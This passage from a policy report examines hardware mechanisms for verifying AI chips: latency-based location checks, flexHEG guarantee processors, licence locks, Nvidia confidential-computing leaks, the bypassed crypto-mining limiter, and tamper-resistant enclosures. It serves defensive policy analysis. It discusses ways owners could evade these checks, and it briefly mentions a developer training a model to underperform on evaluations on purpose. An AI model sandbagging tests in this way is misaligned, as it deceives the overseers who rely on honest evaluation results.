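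Smuggling figures support monitoring what chips compute much less strongly. A smuggled chip is a problem because of who has it, and the verifier can detect that something is wrong without knowing what the chip is computing. Workload monitoring would matter more for Chinese firms that rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, because a location check cannot catch them. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes this practice. If Megaspeed's chips never left Southeast Asia, the largest figure in the C4ADS analysis also reflects overseas renting. But identity checks on cloud customers would address renting more directly than anything inside the chip, and Ansari rates them as near-term.

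This also weakens the Fund's argument that verification would let Washington sell more freely to friendly countries. On 17 November the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Honest buyers there will suffer from the lack of trust, as the Fund predicted. But the stated concern was that Chinese companies were using the region's data centres to train AI models, and proof that the chips had stayed in Malaysia would not address that.

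Inspections can start sooner than any of this. Rehman, who thinks the Act's deadlines are too long, points out that the Act requires only "periodic" audits, which would give an owner time to move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Commerce could instead require short-notice visits, which would take inspectors and money but no changes to the chips.

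## Starting with a small feature or building a general one

Supporters of early action disagree about how much the first version should do. The smallest proposal is a location check that makers could add to chips already on sale. The largest is flexHEG, the sealed extra processor that could check almost any rule governments later agree on. Several designs fall in between, and some people support more than one. Onni Aarne, whose estimate of development times Ansari used, co-wrote proposals for a location check, a licensing module and the general processor within about 15 months. Supporters disagree mostly about what to build first and how much to promise for it.

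### Timing a chip's reply

The fullest account of the small option is IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Asher Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The verifier sets up servers, called landmarks, in data centres whose positions it knows. A check puts a clock on the challenge and signed reply used in attestation:

1. The landmark starts the clock as it sends the challenge.
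2. It stops the clock when the chip's reply arrives, and checks the signature.
3. The landmark halves the elapsed time and multiplies it by the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled. The result is the greatest possible distance to the chip.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. It may be much closer, because cables bend, routers delay traffic and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond of delay adds 100 km to this limit, so an owner cannot make a distant chip look near by deliberately slowing the reply.

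IAPS tested the method with real network times from a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts a chip there within 933 km of the landmark and rules out China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a circle with a radius of 4,848 km that covers Japan and much of China. The slower reply means the verifier cannot rule out China, though it does not prove the chip is in Shanghai. IAPS would treat that result as a reason to investigate.

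A location check works best when the verifier asks a narrow question. IAPS distinguishes finding a chip that could be anywhere from confirming that it is outside a restricted country. To find a chip, software combines distance circles from several landmarks and picks the most likely spot, but a cheat can mislead it by delaying some replies more than others. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which such attacks moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74 per cent chance of going undetected. To confirm that a chip is outside a restricted country, the verifier can set a time limit and fail any chip that replies late. IAPS thinks this narrower version is "probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible", while the general one still has unsolved problems.

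Faster links are a harder problem than delay. IAPS warns that a cheat could lease a private fibre line to avoid the congestion of the public internet. This would defeat only a verifier who had assumed a speed below that of light in fibre to allow for ordinary traffic. A laser or radio link through air or space is faster than fibre, carrying signals at nearly 300,000 km a second. If the verifier assumed that speed, the circle for the honest chip in Tokyo would grow to 1,400 km and reach Shanghai, which is about 1,360 km from Osaka. From experiments with real network times, IAPS concluded that this stricter rule might fail to clear honest chips in more than half of cases.

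More landmarks would help. A chip in Seoul, about 600 km from the Chinese port of Qingdao, would have to respond to a landmark in the same city within 6 milliseconds. One in Gdańsk, about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, would have only 1 millisecond. IAPS estimates that several dozen landmarks would be enough for the whole world. Poor routing could still make chips fail even when they are where their owners say they are, since traffic between Seoul and Shanghai takes about as long on average as traffic between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far away.

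Even a perfect time limit on a chip's reply doesn't show what work the chip is doing, and the verifier gets no reply from a disconnected chip. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, presents the first limitation as an advantage in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), because it protects customers' privacy.

The most serious gap is that a smuggler could steal a chip's key and leave it on a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur while the chip went to Shenzhen. The computer's replies to location checks would still arrive on time. James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip and difficult to remove. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, responds to the threat by proposing to recognise each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of a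 key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

An attacker could also take over the landmark servers. IAPS cites work in which controlling a third of them shifted the estimated position by about 700 km. But the verifier owns the servers and can repair or replace them without changing the chips.

### A processor that could check almost any rule

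The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set two conditions for the general option. It should not be technically viable to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, even by sophisticated physical tampering. Decision-makers should also be as free as possible to change what the device checks "without retooling the hardware".

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a design based on these conditions in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A second chip, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, and a tamper-proof enclosure holds both. The processor can read all data and instructions passing in either direction. It can also encrypt and sign outgoing data, so a remote verifier can trust its reports.

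To limit the computing used to train a model, the processors pass signed receipts along with the work. If three chips contribute 20, 30 and 50 units of computation to one intermediate result, the processors attach a receipt for 100 units, which goes with that result to the next stage. At the end, the verifier might see only a signed statement that the whole model took less than an agreed total, so the details of the training stay secret.

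It is harder to prove that a developer has not trained a larger model somewhere else. The developer would need receipts for all the work in its data centres, including records of idle time, and the total would have to match what the chips could have done. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting. Because it covers only chips the verifier knows about, they would also want a register of powerful chips and monitoring of the factories that make them.

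The same processor could run a test on a model and release only the score, without showing the model to the tester or the questions to the developer. Researchers have built a prototype of such a test with existing confidential computing. A developer might still train the model to do badly on purpose, which Petrie and colleagues describe as a very difficult open problem.

Any of these checks can also be used as a restriction. A processor that can count computation can refuse to continue past a limit, and one that can time a reply from a landmark can stop a chip that has moved. Petrie and colleagues write that merely reporting a location doesn't require the full design, because the device only has to identify itself reliably. They add that physically protecting the key would make the device's answers much more trustworthy. That protection could be added to a location check without the rest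 of the general system.

David Dalrymple's original idea was a device that would apply agreed rules automatically, with no bugs, no possibility of tampering and no need to tell any authority where it was. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, are confident that some variant is feasible but acknowledge that "early versions may need to compromise on security and the sophistication of supported rules". They now consider key parts of that idea infeasible, at least at first. A chip cannot observe whether its user means harm, and they think nobody could justify trusting the device completely before it had seen wide use. Early versions would therefore need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a list of the chips' owners and locations.

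Developers could also try to get round a limit by training several smaller models as parts of one system. Each model would stay below the threshold, and the chips could not easily detect that the models belonged together. Petrie and colleagues expect the smaller models to perform worse, and suggest adjusting the limits to allow for this.

Supporters of the general option would also start small, but they would build the first version as a step toward the larger system, whereas a location check might never be extended. Operators would first use the security features in existing chips, and a custom network card could act as the guarantee processor for a whole server, with locks, seals and cameras for protection. Governments might then require the design for some exports. Rival states would adopt it only later, after testing it and redesigning parts of it.

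### Licences, fixed groups and security modules

Offline licensing would make a chip stop working unless its owner kept renewing a licence from a regulator. Petrie and colleagues explain that the design relies on expiry because an owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a shutdown command, but cannot block the end of a licence. A smuggled chip would eventually stop even if it was disconnected and nobody knew where it was, which closes a gap in location checks.

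*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) gives the most optimistic timetable. It describes a minimal version of licensing that chipmakers could deliver as a firmware update, possibly within a year, to existing chips with certain fairly common security features. This is compatible with Ansari's view that licensing still needs research, because a minimal firmware version could arrive long before one that withstands an owner with a laboratory. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes staged deadlines for a similar reason. It estimates that a delay-based location check would need little extra time, but that some other mechanisms may need years of research to be secure.

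Another approach limits how chips connect to each other. Training a large model usually takes many chips exchanging data at high speed. A maker could sell chips in fixed sets that communicate quickly with each other but slowly with everything else, so each set would be useful for modest jobs but poorly suited to very large ones. Nobody would have to monitor the chips or issue licences. But training over slow connections is already making such limits less useful, and the maker may be unable to switch to a different restriction.

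RAND, an American research organisation, examined both licensing and fixed sets in a working paper of January 2024. Its subtitle refers to technical solutions that would "exempt items" from export controls, so its purpose was narrower than that of flexHEG's designers. According to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper considered which export-control goals such mechanisms could support, how attackers might defeat them and what protection would help. Lennart Heim, the critic of premature advocacy, was one of its seven authors.

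*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the licensing module that Aarne proposed. Every high-performance data-centre chip would contain a hardened security module that blocked the chip unless its firmware was valid and up to date. The module would also check for a licence where the rules required one. Regulators could change the rules through software updates, and owners who refused a security repair could not keep using the chip.

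CNAS proposes introducing verification features in stages. Makers would first put a simple licence into the firmware of exported chips, as an extra precaution where the risk of smuggling is high. They would then make the hardware show signs of tampering, which would be enough where inspectors could visit occasionally. Later generations of chips would resist tampering well enough to make inspections less necessary. CNAS says existing security features need strengthening before governments rely on them against a determined owner.

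The report also argues that once powerful chips contain these features, governments "need not" use them immediately and could wait for a threat to appear, then respond quickly. In a follow-up that December, CNAS (2024) suggested a way to get the features built without requiring every company to include them. The Commerce Department would publish a list of security and governance features and promise that new export restrictions would not apply to chips that had them.

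Representative Bill Foster's plan for 2027 combines several of these ideas. Foster (2025) described its elements in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk to AI researchers: circuitry that proves a chip's location, licences that expire, and international cooperation on licensing GPUs. The licensing bill would go much further than the Chip Security Act because it would restrict chips, not just report on them. Foster's support for both gives chip makers some reason to suspect that a location check would be followed by restrictions.

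| Design | What it checks or limits | What happens when the check fails | Main change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Distance from a landmark | The chip keeps running and someone investigates | Firmware, plus landmarks |
| Offline licensing | Whether the owner has a current licence | The chip stops | Firmware for a minimal version |
| Fixed sets | Which chips can communicate at high speed | The chip works only within its set | Limits on the connections between chips |
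| CNAS module | Firmware version and, where required, a licence | The chip stops | A hardened security module |
| FlexHEG | Any rule the processor can evaluate | Depends on the rule | An enclosure and a guarantee processor |

### The case for each

A small feature gives attackers less code to exploit. A location check requires the chip to sign a challenge, which data-centre GPUs can already do. A guarantee processor has to read all the traffic, follow a job across thousands of devices, and accept new rules. Each of those tasks needs more code with access to secrets, and mistakes in that code could let an attacker in.

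A successful attack could also do more damage to a general system than to a small feature. Security engineers use the term class break for a single attack that works on every device of the same design. A class break in a location check would let smugglers hide where their chips were. If states relied on flexHEG for a treaty, a class break could also let a government conceal training runs behind receipts that looked genuine. Licences and protection for secret models might fail at the same time, because they all depend on one processor.

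The small feature still depends on the chip's root of trust. An attacker who extracted the keys behind it could defeat the location check and perhaps the confidential computing that customers already use. The feature adds little new code, but it doesn't make the root of trust any more secure.

A small feature may also be harder to repair in smuggled chips, whose owners can skip firmware updates. The CNAS module would force owners to install each update by not running without it, so the broader design is safer in this respect. But this would require giving the maker or regulator the power to stop chips, and a faulty update could then stop honest customers' chips too.

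The two options also must meet different standards. IAPS compares its location check to an email spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through. The check is worthwhile if it catches careless smugglers and forces the others to spend more. The *flex HEGs memo* calls for a device that nobody can bypass, because a state would be staking its security on a rival's compliance. Petrie and colleagues think a less secure version could still build some confidence alongside other evidence. That is plausible, but such a version would supplement inspections instead of replacing them.

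The strongest reason to build a general feature is that rules change faster than chips. The United States introduced its controls on AI chips in 2022, revised them in October 2023 and announced a new worldwide framework in January 2025. By May 2025 the Trump administration was working to replace that framework. If a feature takes four years to spread, the rule it was meant for could easily be gone by then.

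Most of those changes would not require a new location check, though. If Washington adds a country to its restricted list or removes one, the verifier changes the permitted area on its own servers, and the chip signs challenges as before. A fixed limit on connections is much more vulnerable to policy changes, because the rule is built into the product. The verifier should therefore keep as much of the rule as possible outside the chip, whatever the first feature is.

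A location check cannot be adapted to verify rules that don't concern where chips are. The January 2025 framework would have made certain foreign data centres protect the models they ran from theft, even by their own staff. Proof that the chips were still in the building would not have shown that the models were protected, and it would not show compliance with a treaty limiting training either. Location checks might still have some use between states, since O'Gara and colleagues suggest that accurate locations could help governments cooperate to keep advanced chips away from terrorist groups.

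CNAS's idea of installing general features early and leaving them unused would avoid a redesign later. But attackers could buy the chips and study the dormant features for years before anyone depended on them. Makers would also learn little about how the features behaved in ordinary use, and buyers would have to trust that nobody would switch on the controls without their consent.

### Evidence that would decide between them

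Petrie and colleagues recommend finding out whether a firmware update could turn any of the processors already inside AI chips and servers into a guarantee processor. The answer would be the most useful engineering result. If an update could do this, nobody would need to choose between a small feature and a general one at the design stage. Makers could release the location check now and add other checks once researchers had shown that they worked. If it could not, the case for starting work on new hardware would be much stronger.

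Someone also has to show that receipts work on a real training job spread over many chips while a separate team tries to hide some of the computation. Until then, a general processor's flexibility would have little practical use, because nobody has yet managed to write the rules that would need it. Petrie and colleagues list this kind of protocol among the first things to develop, and researchers can start on ordinary confidential computing equipment.

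The claim that a general design is easier to attack can also be tested. A maker could give the same specialists two versions of one chip, with and without the additional functions, and compare the number and seriousness of the flaws they found. If the extra functions produced few serious flaws, the security argument for starting small would be much weaker. The test would be more informative if the specialists tried to defeat many chips of each version, because an attack that takes weeks of laboratory work on each chip would matter far less than a class break, which can be repeated on every chip with little extra work.

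Deploying a location check would show how often compliant chips miss the time limit and how many owners stop responding, but not whether governments will want to verify workloads. That depends on what they are willing to agree to. Lawmakers have so far moved away from workload verification, dropping it from the Chip Security Act. If a government made limits on training part of a serious negotiation, there would be demand for the general design.

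## Whether added features open new security holes

Opponents of a mandate say that verification features would make chips less safe for their owners. Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law fears that the features could leak chips' locations or allow remote shutdowns. Much of the other evidence on chip security shows instead that an owner could fool the verifier. That would weaken export enforcement, but it wouldn't endanger a hospital or an army that depends on the chips.

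### Three kinds of harm

A verification feature can go wrong in three ways:

- **False report.** The verifier accepts a wrong statement, such as a reply that seems to place a smuggled chip in Malaysia.
- **Leak.** Someone learns what the owner wanted to keep private, such as where the chips are, what they are computing or the contents of a model.
- **Outside control.** Someone other than the owner slows, stops or commands the chip.

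False reports, which the chip's owner often arranges, harm the government that relies on the check. Leaks and outside control harm the owner. The likelihood of each harm depends on what the feature does.

| Design | False report | Leak | Outside control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed reply to a challenge | Yes, if someone copies the key | Identity, firmware version and rough location | Only through a bug in the new code |
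| Workload report | Yes, and also by leaving work out | Possibly the model, the data or the pattern of work | Only through a bug, but in more code |
| Licence lock | Yes, if someone forges a licence | Little, unless the licence depends on the workload | Yes, because stopping the chip is its purpose |

The challenge and the chip's signed reply contain none of the owner's data. The reply does reveal the chip's rough location to anyone who times it, so the maker has to decide who may send challenges. If the chip answers everyone, anyone with enough servers could map where chips are. If it answers only challenges signed by an approved verifier, an attacker must first steal the verifier's key. The verifier's own records are probably an easier target. The Chip Security Act would permit the Commerce Department to keep a list of exported chips, and a thief who copied that list would not need to find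 a flaw in any chip.

A mistake in code that handles messages from strangers could still let an attacker run other instructions on the chip. That code can be short, however, and the host computer can pass the messages along, so the chip needs no internet connection of its own. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is therefore right that a software location check adds no new hardware vulnerability, though new firmware can have flaws too. Makers already take that risk whenever they update a chip.

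A workload report is much more dangerous to the owner because it has to observe the work. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), even the H100 has no built-in usage log that would reveal tampering. A chipmaker would have to add one, and a log detailed enough to expose cheating may also contain information worth stealing. The June 2026 post on trusted execution environments by a MIRI fellow gives the example of counters inside a processor, which could help an auditor compare the declared work with the work actually done. Researchers have shown that such counters can also reveal secrets from protected workloads.

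A licence lock deliberately gives an outside party control over whether a chip runs. CNAS (2024) notes that some commercial products already use hardware licences of this kind. An attacker who stole the key used to issue licences could keep smuggled chips running, which would harm the regulator. An attacker who sabotaged the issuing office could do more damage, because honest customers' chips would stop working as their licences expired. An ordinary outage at the office would have the same effect if it lasted long enough.

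*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to reduce this danger. One is to require several parties to approve any decision to restrict chips. The other is to have a small, known group of the owner's own chips issue the licences while the verifier watches their communications, so that the verifier sees every licence but cannot refuse one. The issuing chips could still be sabotaged, so the owner would keep spares in secure places.

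### What researchers found in Nvidia's protected mode

Many proposals would reuse the confidential computing features of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, so the current security of those features matters. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, examined them on the H100. The study first appeared in July 2025 and was later revised for a 2026 conference.

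The researchers' machine had eight H100s but did not support protection across several GPUs, so they assigned one to a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the operator is not meant to read. They assumed an attacker who controls the host computer and can watch or alter traffic between it and the GPU. They left out attacks that open the chip, which fall under physical tampering, and attacks that only stop the service, since an operator can always do that. The study therefore provides evidence about leaks and altered commands but hardly any about remote shutdown.

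The researchers recorded messages between Nvidia's software and the chip, added monitoring to the public parts of the driver's code, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. They also checked how much of the chip's control area the host could read. In ordinary mode, 7.94 per cent of about 4.2 million locations returned a value. In protected mode, only 1,042 did, or about 0.02 per cent. The researchers could not tell what those locations do, because Nvidia does not publish that information, and they asked the company why the locations need to stay readable.

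They then looked at six routes by which data and commands pass between the host and the GPU.

| Route | Finding |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Contents encrypted, but labels readable; an attacker might disturb the order or repetition of commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Contents protected; timing might reveal the size of large transfers |
| Reports of memory errors | Contents encrypted; an outsider can see that an error occurred, at low risk |
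| Shared management of memory | Most structures protected; some control data exposed, though signature checks may block misuse |
| Erasing used memory | Commands signed but readable; completion signals unprotected |
| CUDA, Nvidia's system for running programs on its GPUs | Unknown, because key software is closed |

None of these findings shows that an attacker could read a customer's model or forge an attestation report. Gu and colleagues concluded that Nvidia now protects most bulk data and commands, but that the remaining leaks could let an attacker infer what a chip is doing and sometimes interfere with it. They recommended encrypting the labels and hiding the timing differences, and reported their findings to Nvidia.

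Gu and colleagues blame part of the weakness in Nvidia's security design on the company's need to stay compatible with older software, which led it to add new protections on top of components it had not designed for them. A workload report would add another layer to the same system. But a security feature can also make an owner safer. Switching on the protected mode closed off nearly all of the control area that the host could previously read.

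The closed parts are the bigger difficulty. CUDA handles users' models and datasets, but the researchers could offer only what they call reasoned speculation about how Nvidia protects them there. They also could not inspect the chip's firmware, where a location check would probably go. The flaws they found in the parts they could inspect do not show whether the closed parts are secure.

### Why experts distrust the hardware

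Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and set out six obstacles to confidence in the security features of AI chips. Their RAND working paper had not gone through formal peer review.

| Obstacle | What Baker and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Individual researchers with small budgets have defeated the security features of leading companies |
| Weak security practices | Chip makers rarely hire leading outside experts to attack their products, and leading AI chips lack a module used only for security |
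| Performance against security | Makers have commercial reasons to favour faster chips and earlier releases |
| Untrusted supply chains | The verifier may distrust the companies that design and make the chip |
| Untrusted surroundings | An adversary may control the building and the computers around the chip |
| Lack of adaptability | Makers usually cannot repair flaws in the circuits after manufacture |

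The first two are problems in current practice, and the authors regard the other four as inherent to this kind of hardware. On the track record, they cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to defeat an Intel security component with a high official certification, and Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Some products have improved, however. People used to break the startup protections on iPhones regularly, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update.

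These obstacles mostly make false reports more likely. Baker and colleagues ask whether one state could rely on chips in a rival's data centres, where the owner is the suspected cheat. The owner's control of the building doesn't put the owner at risk, but weak testing and pressure to release early leave flaws that strangers could also use against the owner. When Baker and colleagues wrote their paper, Nvidia stated that it had no bug bounty programme, under which a company pays outsiders who report flaws. The lack of such a programme would matter more if governments required new firmware on every exported chip.

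Baker and colleagues expect that without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will have flaws that let owners bypass them, "especially for complex or dynamic mechanisms". But they accept that existing features may be secure enough. This is a stronger argument for starting with the signed reply than for rejecting every feature.

One proposal is to move the harder checks to separate devices, such as network monitors or power sensors. Engineers could design these solely for security and replace them without changing the AI chips. A separate device could also hide spying or sabotage functions, so the parties would agree on a simple, open design, take apart a random sample, and keep the devices off the internet so that the verifier couldn't send one harmful message to many of them at once. The devices would also require the host's consent.

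### A valid report on only part of the work

A chip's report can be accurate and still mislead the verifier. Attestation measures particular software, usually as it starts, and anything it doesn't measure can differ without changing the report. Engineers call this incomplete measurement. For example, if a program's behaviour depends on a settings file that the chip did not measure, two machines can give identical reports and behave differently. The MIRI fellow writes that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized these gaps in its audit of WhatsApp's design for private AI processing. She considers them perhaps the most likely way for such systems to fail.

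The problem is worse when the verifier wants to know about all the work in a data centre. An auditor may confirm that one protected virtual machine runs approved software while the operator runs something else in a second one on the same equipment. The two are isolated by design, so a valid report on the first contains no information about the second.

The fellow's example is a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, which declares all its work except 1 per cent:

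- The whole data centre performs 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^19 operations a second.
- The hidden 1 per cent performs 10^17 operations a second.
- Reaching 10^24 operations takes 10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

The total of 10^24 is the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, and the fellow rounds the time to about 100 days. Real training rarely uses a chip's full speed, and at 40 per cent of it the hidden run would take about 289 days. But a hidden run in a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would take less than 12 days at full speed. To keep a hidden run in the original data centre below the threshold for a year, the verifier would have to account for all but about 0.3 per cent of the chips' capacity.

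Power readings, surprise challenges and re-running samples of declared work might narrow the gap, but the fellow thinks there is no settled design for accounting for all the work. Closer monitoring would help but also collect more information that could leak, so a workload report that is more reliable for the verifier may be less safe for the owner. A location check mostly avoids this trade-off.

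### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold millions of ordinary buyers a feature that detects a particular workload and restricts it.

In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards meant for video games. On 18 February, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver for its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by around 50 per cent. According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, a company representative said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware would stop users from removing the limit.

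Nvidia itself broke the RTX 3060's mining limit within three weeks of the card's launch on 25 February by releasing a test driver that lacked part of the limiting code. The cards accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature. Nvidia withdrew it, but copies had already spread. The driver also had no expiry date, according to Smith (2021) in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. The damage was partial because the driver ran only on Windows and some other checks still worked.

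Nvidia nevertheless extended the limit that May to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, as Nvidia's Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Miners later recovered about 70 per cent of full speed. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that removed the limit entirely on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* cites an outside test in which an RTX 3080 Ti went from at most 88 million calculations a second to 117 million. Nvidia restored the limit in a newer driver, but Guru3D's *NVIDIA Re-Enables LHR On Its Graphics Cards With New Driver* noted that miners could keep using the old driver.

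Ethereum stopped using graphics cards for mining on 15 September 2022, and Nvidia dropped the crypto-mining limiter on its RTX 30-series cards about a month later. By then, the limiter could be mostly, if not entirely, bypassed, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022).

The limiter illustrates the weakness of software that inspects workloads on a machine owned by someone who wants to defeat it. Thousands of people had a financial reason to remove the limiter, and they did so completely in about 15 months. Its history also shows that a signature proves who issued the software, not whether the software works. An attestation check would have identified the faulty driver as genuine until Nvidia removed it from the list of approved versions.

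The limiter is much weaker evidence that such features endanger owners. None of these accounts describes an outsider using it to read someone's data or disable a card. It did hurt owners by slowing work it was not aimed at. PC Gamer found that an RTX 3080 Ti mined Ethereum Classic, a separate currency with a nearly identical method, at 75 million calculations a second with the limit and 103 million without it. A rule against certain kinds of AI training could slow permitted work in the same way, which is a reason to prefer reporting to restriction while detection is unreliable.

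### What would settle the question

The evidence that would settle whether a location check endangers chip owners is in Nvidia's closed firmware. An independent team would need to read the code that handles challenges and find out what else that code can reach. If it can only read the chip's identity and sign a reply, the case that the check endangers owners would be much weaker. If it can also load firmware or read a customer's memory, O'Grady's warning would be well founded, and Nvidia should separate those functions before any government requires the check. Nvidia could answer a smaller question now by explaining the 1,042 readable locations.

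A workload report needs to pass two tests. Its designers would have to account for nearly all of a data centre's capacity while the operator tried to hide some, and other specialists would have to measure how much the same records reveal about the owner's models. To test a licence lock, a willing operator could cut off the supply of licences to a test cluster and measure how long the chips keep working and how quickly they recover. If honest customers could not keep working through a failure at the licensing office, the lock would be unsafe for them even if nobody attacked it.

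## Whether the hardware can resist tampering by a state

An independent review of Nvidia's firmware would not protect a chip from an owner who takes it apart. A state is the hardest owner to stop, because it may hold thousands of identical chips for years and has little to fear from another country's courts. If it also runs the data centre, the guards there will protect the people opening the machines instead of keeping them out.

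Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid licence costs or reporting would mostly attack the firmware or disguise their work, and existing protections such as signed firmware can in principle stop them. Well-funded groups outside government could physically attack selected chips with commercially available equipment. States can also use specialised laboratories where engineers examine and alter individual circuits. O'Gara and colleagues note that some of this equipment is getting cheaper, so the gap between the tiers may narrow.

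Hardware security research offers less help here than its long history suggests. O'Gara and colleagues point out that research on physical tampering focuses on smart cards and other small, low-power chips. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts and combines several pieces of silicon in one package.

### Kinds of protection and how laboratories grade them

| Protection | What it does | Existing example |
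|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | Does not stop an attack, but lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that one has happened | Seals on monitored nuclear material |
| Tamper-resistant | Raises the cost of an attack beyond what some attackers can afford | The chip in a bank card |
| Tamper-responsive | Detects an intrusion and reacts, usually by erasing secret keys | IBM's cryptographic coprocessors, which guard keys for banks and other users |

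O'Gara and colleagues call protection "tamper-proof" only if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to defeat it. A device can therefore be tamper-proof against a smuggling ring but only tamper-resistant against a government.

The best-known grading system is FIPS 140, a US government standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys. Accredited laboratories test each device and the government certifies it at one of four levels. The standard covers much more than physical security, but on that subject each level adds to the one below:

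| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts, with no special protection |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys, with defences against abnormal voltage and temperature |

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that the standard's designers did not explicitly aim to stop state attackers. A level 4 certificate shows that a device passed a laboratory's tests, but a state can spend far longer attacking the device than any certifier can spend testing it. The agenda calls for specifications that go beyond the standard. It cites a development time of 18 months to four years, the same range that Ansari takes from Aarne and colleagues, so it may not be an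 independent estimate.

Few products have reached level 4. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the flexHEG study, counted four such devices on sale in April 2025, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although attackers had broken an older IBM coprocessor. This record is only weak evidence that the devices can resist a state, because the makers publish little about their defences and a government that broke one would have good reason to keep it secret.

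### FlexHEG's enclosure

The fullest proposal for protecting an AI chip against a state is the enclosure around flexHEG's extra processor. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) lists its requirements. If a device that nobody can bypass is out of reach, a "somewhat easier goal" is to make each bypass too expensive to be worthwhile. The enclosure must also let heat out, fit existing racks, and raise few false alarms, and nobody should be able to trigger its defences on many chips at once.

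It would work like this:

1. A fine mesh of conductors runs through the walls. Sensors measure its electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills into it. Other sensors watch for radiation, lasers, and sudden changes in voltage or temperature.
2. A battery keeps the sensors running while the chip is unplugged. If the battery also fails, the device treats this as an intrusion.
3. When the sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its keys, so it can no longer sign reports.
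4. If the designers choose, the device also disables the AI chip permanently, for example by setting thousands of microscopic one-time switches throughout its circuits.

The fourth step matters for rules that stop a chip working without permission, because an owner who only wants to compute and doesn't care about signing reports loses little if the keys are erased. But the step would also put a means of destroying the chip inside an enclosure built for reporting. Petrie and colleagues would therefore keep the sensors and the response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

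Heat looks like a solvable problem. The 2024 report calculated that a copper wall 2 cm thick around a 700-watt chip would leave the chip about 42°C hotter than the outside surface, which is tolerable if the outside is cool. Newer chips are harder to cool, since Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. *Technical Options* suggests circulating liquid inside the enclosure and passing the heat through its wall. Engineers still have to show that the openings for this would not let an attacker in, which O'Gara and colleagues list among their open questions.

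An enclosure around a whole server tray or rack is quicker to design than one fitted closely to each chip. But one successful breach gives access to many chips, and technicians can't replace a failed chip without opening the seal. Designers could include spare chips from the start, though this works better for some network layouts than others.

False alarms could also be expensive. If 20,000 chips had enclosures and one in a thousand went off by mistake each year, the owner would lose 20 chips, worth $600,000 at $30,000 each. That is a small fraction of the fleet's value, but a chip that dies in the middle of a training run may interrupt thousands of others. Nobody knows the false-alarm rate, because existing anti-tamper methods have had little testing on high-performance chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that researchers may need the chip designers' cooperation to run those tests, and suggest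 starting with reprogrammable chips as stand-ins.

The designers of flexHEG, who want the technology to succeed, have become less optimistic that its enclosure can resist a state. The 2024 report said it was unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, *Technical Options* judged that states "can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures", though it could not estimate the cost per device. No one can therefore promise a government that flexHEG is tamper-proof, but the enclosure could still be useful, depending on whether a break costs $100 or $100,000 a chip.

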